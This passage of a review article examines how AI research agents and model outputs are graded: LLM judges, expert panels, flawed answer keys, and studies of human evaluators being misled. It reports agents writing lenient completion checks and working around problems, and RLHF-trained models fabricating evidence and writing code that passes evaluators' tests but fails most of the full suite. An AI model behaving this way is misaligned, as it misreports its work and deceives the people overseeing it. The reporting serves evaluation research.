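On individual conditions, however, Claude was the more consistent judge. Its four ratings matched on 94.9% of the conditions about deliverables and scientific results, compared with 89.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The contrast probably arises because a paper must meet every condition to pass. Changing the rating on one condition lets a paper pass if that was the only condition it failed, but makes no difference if the paper clearly fails five others. Claude's inconsistent ratings seem to have fallen more often on the deciding conditions.

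Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested how much the results depended on the judge by having a model from another company regrade 30 submissions for integrity, using the official instructions and rubrics. This model passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had, but it ranked the companies' agents in the same order. The matching order is some evidence that GPT-6 Astra's bias did not create the ranking, but the sample was too small to rule out that GPT-6 Astra favoured its own company's models.

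Some analyses in *Into the Unknown* also cover only 105 of the 135 submissions. To find out why agents failed, the researchers examined the working records of 64 of those 105. The paper describes this sample as covering all nine agents, but its list of cases includes only seven of them. The list omits GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the three agents that ever passed the integrity check.

In 58 of the 64 records, the agent was too lenient in checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the program that launched the runs. It then wrote a completion check based on the same faulty list, so the check showed that 41 of 41 runs had finished. In 34 records, an agent recognised a problem and reported it or worked around it instead of fixing it. These habits may be less common in the two missing agents, which met more of the conditions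 than the others.

### Grading after reading, without fixed conditions

Authors can also read an agent's paper first and then decide what they think of it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One was about controlling the personas language models adopt, and the other about detecting when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resemble the data it was prepared for.

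An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, and $3,000 for model usage. The original authors then graded the agent's work on a conference review form, which has broad headings such as quality, clarity and originality, but no list of results that a paper must achieve.

The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, and both sets of authors confidently rejected them. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. A rubric written in advance could include a general question about whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, but the judge would still have to recognise this overgeneralisation itself.

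Because the reviewers read without fixed conditions, they could also credit a finding they had not asked for, which a checklist of required results would have left out. The persona agent trained a model on the style of harmful responses, without the harmful content, and found that this did not make it misbehave more broadly. The reviewers considered this potentially interesting, although it did not answer the main question.

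This freedom also makes the verdicts harder to check. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months developing their own answers to the same questions, so they might have marked down an approach because it was not theirs. They were also co-authors of the study, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The AI papers were apparently poor enough that these biases mattered little, but the same biases could decide the verdict on a better paper.

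Setting conditions in advance reduces the risk that an expert will raise the standard after seeing the result. It also lets a few scientists' work support the grading of 135 papers, whereas Kirgis and colleagues studied only two because detailed reviews can take experts days. But conditions set in advance can't show what the scientist would think of an unexpected argument. Asking the scientist afterwards can reveal gaps in the rubric. Lee and colleagues did this for a few papers per task, and they suggest turning the scientists' criticisms into new conditions as agents improve.

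Kirgis and colleagues also compared the authors' reviews with AI reviews that the agents had obtained while working. A copy of the model, given only the finished paper and a review form, rejected every draft. It identified many of the faults the authors later raised, including the hand-picked test cases, but listed them among numerous minor complaints. The agents gave the serious and trivial points similar weight and usually added caveats instead of redesigning the research. Another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

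Both final papers were bad, so the experiment could not show whether the model that rejected every draft was a good judge or would have rejected good papers too.

### Planted failures in research records

A test that includes good work as well as bad can distinguish a perceptive judge from a harsh one. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) gives judges 472 pairs of records or reports from AI research agents, which search for information and write long reports with evidence. The two versions in each pair are identical except for a failure planted in one of them. A judge scores each version separately and is right only if it gives the original a higher score, so marking everything down doesn't help.

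A language model made the faulty version by rewriting only one step of the agent's work or one passage of its report. Two annotators with graduate-level expertise in language processing then confirmed that the altered version contained the failure and the original did not. They agreed closely (kappa = 0.86).

The table gives the percentage of pairs that each of three judges got right, and the best result from any of the 14 judges. The numbers of pairs are calculated from the reported percentages.

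| Planted failure | Pairs | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Best of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: analysis | 40 | 40.0 | 15.0 | 30.0 | 57.5 |
| Reasoning: structure | 29 | 41.4 | 20.7 | 37.9 | 48.3 |
| Reasoning: faithfulness | 71 | 33.8 | 21.1 | 19.7 | 38.0 |
| Tool use: structure | 11 | 90.9 | 81.8 | 63.6 | 90.9 |
| Tool use: faithfulness | 67 | 55.2 | 49.3 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
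| Tool use: groundedness | 54 | 37.0 | 51.9 | 46.3 | 51.9 |
| Report: relevance | 58 | 39.7 | 29.3 | 39.7 | 43.1 |
| Report: faithfulness | 83 | 33.7 | 37.3 | 51.8 | 51.8 |
| Report: expression | 30 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| Report: synthesis | 29 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 55.2 | 65.5 |

Judges did worst on unfaithful reasoning, where even the best one missed 62% of the failures. They also missed most irrelevant material in reports and at least 40% of the unfaithful or ungrounded steps in tool use. The only kind of failure any judge caught reliably was a structural fault in tool use, which had only 11 examples. The researchers found judges especially weak at verifying evidence, which the integrity check in *Into the Unknown* also requires.

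A tie counts as wrong, so a judge can get a low score without scoring the faulty version higher. Qwen3-32B got none of the 140 reasoning pairs right, which could happen if it gave both versions the same score every time. A judge might also have detected a small fault but rated it too minor to change the score. The researchers checked the originals only for the kind of failure they planted, so other errors in the originals could have affected the comparison.

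A judge that did well on one kind of failure could do badly on another. On reasoning failures, the open model GPT-OSS-120B was right 45.7% of the time and the much newer Claude Opus 4.7 was right 19.3% of the time, but on tool-use failures Claude scored 53.0% and GPT-OSS-120B 27.3%. Judges generally did better when grading individual steps or passages than when rating a whole record or report, particularly for structural failures that required tracing the work across several stages.

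## Where expert panels go wrong

Most of the experiments described so far treat an expert panel's verdicts as correct, so a judge loses marks when it rightly disagrees with the panel. Even rare panel mistakes can greatly lower a good judge's score. Suppose a candidate writes 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are faulty. A careful panel catches 95% of the faulty ones, or 475, but also wrongly faults 5% of the correct ones, which is another 475. A judge that made no mistakes would reject only half of the 950 outputs the panel called faulty, so its measured true negative rate would be 50%.

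### Errors in a benchmark that mathematicians wrote

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. Candidates submit only a final answer, so a correct answer can be marked wrong if the problem is badly stated or the answer key has an error.

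When Epoch AI launched its FrontierMath benchmark, second reviews by people had found errors in about one problem in 20, but the true rate was much higher. On May 11, 2026, Epoch announced on the benchmark's page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but wanted people to review the problems thoroughly before it changed any scores. It released a corrected version a month later.

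| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in the new version | 295 | 43 |

The changes affected 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. Mantell and Stewart describe the errors as small but critical. A problem that omits one condition, for example, may have several defensible answers, but the key accepts only one.

All the models' scores rose on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed much the same. Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. If a third of the original problems had fatal errors, even a perfect model could have scored only about 67%, unless it happened to make the same mistakes as the answer key. The errors made strong models look weaker than they were. They probably had little effect on the ranking because most of the strong models lost marks on the same problems.

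A wrong answer key is hard to notice when candidates fail most of the problems anyway. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an earlier correction that shows how better candidates expose such errors. In January 2026, Epoch found a fault in its grading of one Tier 4 problem. Regrading the old answers showed that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved it. Epoch also corrected the wording of a second problem and retested every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4 on it. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem.

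### Whether a second review finds the errors

FrontierMath shows that an independent second review, the usual remedy for experts' mistakes, can miss many errors. The measured error rate depends partly on what counts as an error. According to systems-analysis.ru, an early review of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six missing assumptions. Counting only the wrong answers gives a rate close to the one in 20 that Epoch reported, but if the missing assumptions affected six other problems, the rate was 23%. Because the sample was so small, the true rate could plausibly have been almost 40%.

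A reviewer who reads the author's solution and finds it convincing has checked much less than one who solves the problem from scratch, which can take days. AI models can now attempt every problem, so people can concentrate on the ones where a model's answer differs from the answer key. OpenAI's CriticGPT experiments showed a similar benefit for code, although the critic also reported bugs that did not exist. Outsiders can do little to check FrontierMath, because Epoch has published only 12 of the problems. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of the others.

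Comparing models' answers with the answer key also revealed errors in MMLU, the multiple-choice test that Dorner and colleagues used to measure savings in expert labels. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. They gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and examined 69 questions on which the models' shared answer differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of them, and the models' answer was right on 61.

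This is strong evidence for using models to decide which keys to check, but not for replacing the key with the models' answers. The method also can't find a wrong key that the models agree with. If people recheck only the questions where models lost marks, they will find most of the cases where the key was too harsh but few where it was too generous, so corrections will tend to raise scores.

### When the passing standard is unclear

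Mathematicians can also read a proof correctly and still not know whether to pass it. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, describes the second round of First Proof, a test of how useful AI is for research-level mathematics. The mathematicians met for two days to grade the models' proofs, but some scores remained unsettled because the threshold for a pass was unclear. The best model solved "six or seven" of the ten problems. Adding reviewers would settle that result only if they first agreed how large a gap a passing proof may have.

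Professional work gets harder to grade as models improve. In GDPval, experts agreed with each other less often as the models approached the professionals' standard.

### Trained writers and general readers

Changing who sits on a panel can reverse its verdict. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had people and models write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The 28 human writers came from leading American creative-writing programmes, received $75 per passage and had no time limit. People and models were given the same instructions, which included 20 extracts from the imitated author's work, a description of that author's style, and details of what the passage should contain.

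Some of the AI passages came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which followed the instructions without further training. The others came from versions of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further), each on the complete works of one of 30 living authors. The researchers left out of the training data the original passages that the writers and models had to emulate.

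The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. For some pairs, both groups chose the better-written passage. For others, they also saw a passage by the original author and chose the passage in the pair that was closer to that author's style. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage.

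| AI passage | Question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | Closer in style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted only | Better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Closer in style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned | Better written | 58% | 70% |

The percentages for fine-tuned models come from the paper, and those for prompted models are calculated from its odds ratios. These ratios make the preferences look larger than they were. For example, when judging style, the writers chose the fine-tuned AI passage 74% of the time, or 2.85 times as often as the human one, but the reported odds ratio is 8.16, roughly the square of 2.85. The paper's "six- to eight-fold" preference for human writing over prompted AI text likewise means the writers chose the human passage about two and a half to three times as often.

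A developer testing the prompted models would have reached opposite conclusions about writing quality depending on whether the writers or the general readers judged the text. The two groups may value different things in a passage, so neither was necessarily mistaken. But the general readers agreed with each other very little, with a kappa of 0.08 for the quality of prompted text, compared with 0.41 for the writers. A slight preference can be clear across thousands of comparisons even when one reader's choice barely predicts the next reader's.

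The trained writers seem to have reacted partly to signs of AI authorship. The AI detector Pangram identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among prompted passages, the writers were less likely to choose those Pangram rated as more AI-like, and clichés accounted for part of this effect. General readers were much less sensitive to these signs. Expertise therefore helped the writers reject one recognisable style of AI prose, but fine-tuning removed most of that style.

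The reversal is less certain for any particular author, because the researchers took only one passage from each fine-tuned model and paired it with three human ones. The two tests also covered different sets of authors. All the models date from 2024. Readers who prefer a 450-word AI passage might not prefer a whole AI novel.

### Why a preference is not a check of accuracy

The readers who chose the better-written passage had no source to compare it with, and fiction of this kind makes few claims that could be false. Their task was legitimate, but it differed from grading a summary. Suppose two candidates summarise the novel about the sisters and the sluice, and the one with flat prose correctly names Agnes while the more elegant one wrongly names Ruth. A reader who has not read the novel will probably prefer the elegant summary, and adding a hundred similar readers will make the wrong result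 look more certain.

Expert readers may have the same problem if nobody asks them about accuracy. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts tested a system that answered questions about research papers. All of them compared its answers with the papers, but when it supplied full citations, only one expert in ten set out to check that they were correct. The others noticed wrong citations by chance. The experts still cared about accuracy, since most preferred a system that said it could not answer to one that attempted an unreliable answer.

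Such omissions are more likely to matter when answers are fluent. Across three rounds of testing in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators became worse at recognising chatbots' errors as the answers became more fluent and plausible.

A developer can ask graders about accuracy separately and require them to check it against a source. This can reveal differences that would be missed with a single preference question. For example, Liu and colleagues' crowd workers rated two models above human writers for coherence but not for faithfulness. The faithfulness ratings could still be wrong, however, and graders need time to use the source.

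Showing readers the original passage also does not reliably make them agree. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the writers who judged the text saw the original author's passage only when they judged style. They agreed more about style than about quality for text from prompted models (kappa of 0.58 against 0.41), but less about style than about quality for text from fine-tuned models (0.54 against 0.67).

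### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Models can also learn to write answers that people wrongly accept. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people approve of. Developers usually collect human ratings, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward. If people approve of convincing wrong answers, the model can learn to produce more of them.

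Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models, Llama 2 7B and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek Coder, both now long out of date. Llama answered questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. DeepSeek Coder wrote programs to solve difficult algorithmic problems.

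The researchers tried two rewards for the reading questions. One imitated people's evaluations of answers and arguments for this task, and the other imitated votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the student evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, evaluated the reading answers. They had the passage but only three minutes for each question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code. The table shows how often the evaluators accepted wrong outputs before and after the training.

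| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their outputs more often. With the first reading reward, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

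The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite.

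### What the experiment can still support

Later work casts serious doubt on the claim that ordinary RLHF caused this behaviour. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found major bugs. The training program cut the reading passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model could still learn to be persuasive on those questions, even though it could not learn to answer them correctly.

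The critics then repeated the experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. When they used the newer Llama 3.1 and made the set-up more realistic, the misleading behaviour disappeared, though the model still learned little useful. When they also fixed the bugs, training appeared to make the model much more accurate. They reran only one of the three experiments, and they do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

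The evaluators accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models, whether or not the bugs were what made those answers persuasive. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the weakness of hurried human grading than about the usual effects of RLHF.

More time is an obvious remedy for the reading task, though Wen and colleagues did not compare different time limits, and longer reading might not expose every false argument. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,750 words, which takes 15 minutes to read once at 250 words a minute. Evaluators had three minutes, so they had to search for relevant lines or trust the model's quotations. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people can answer these questions when they have long enough.

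For programs, a better test suite would probably help more than a few extra minutes. The full suites averaged 34 tests, and people had designed them without a time limit. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead of simulated human approval, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often.

### Persuasion and feedback in 2026

Newer experiments suggest that people don't necessarily learn to distrust a bad adviser. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic, probability and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and could change their answers. In an earlier trial, students got only 47% of the questions right, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing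 between two options.

The researchers instructed some AI advisers to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the helpful advisers 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful advisers persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful ones 38%. That difference was not reliable, so people had failed to notice that an adviser was always wrong.

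A good record can also make a later mistake more persuasive. In the first experiment, advisers that had been right in all four earlier conversations were still persuasive when they argued for a false answer in the fifth. In the experiment comparing AI and human advisers, participants trusted the AI advisers 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%. Helpful AI advisers also gained more from their record than helpful human advisers did.

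Ordinary grading differs from these conversations because a grader can often read an output without talking to the model that wrote it. Talking with the AI persuaded participants much more than just being told its answer, so a grader who asks the model to explain a doubtful passage may be easier to mislead than one who checks the passage against a source.

The participants in the first experiment were undergraduates, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators were freelancers and students. Specialists working in their own fields may be harder to persuade, but neither study tested this. Specialists can miss errors too, as the experts who left citations unchecked did, though nobody was trying to persuade them.

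Feedback is the remedy with the best evidence in these experiments. A developer could provide it by adding outputs whose correct verdicts are known to a grader's work and revealing those verdicts soon afterwards. Jones and colleagues warn that timely feedback is unavailable in many fields. This method also depends on the known verdicts being right, which would have been a problem for anyone using the original FrontierMath answers.
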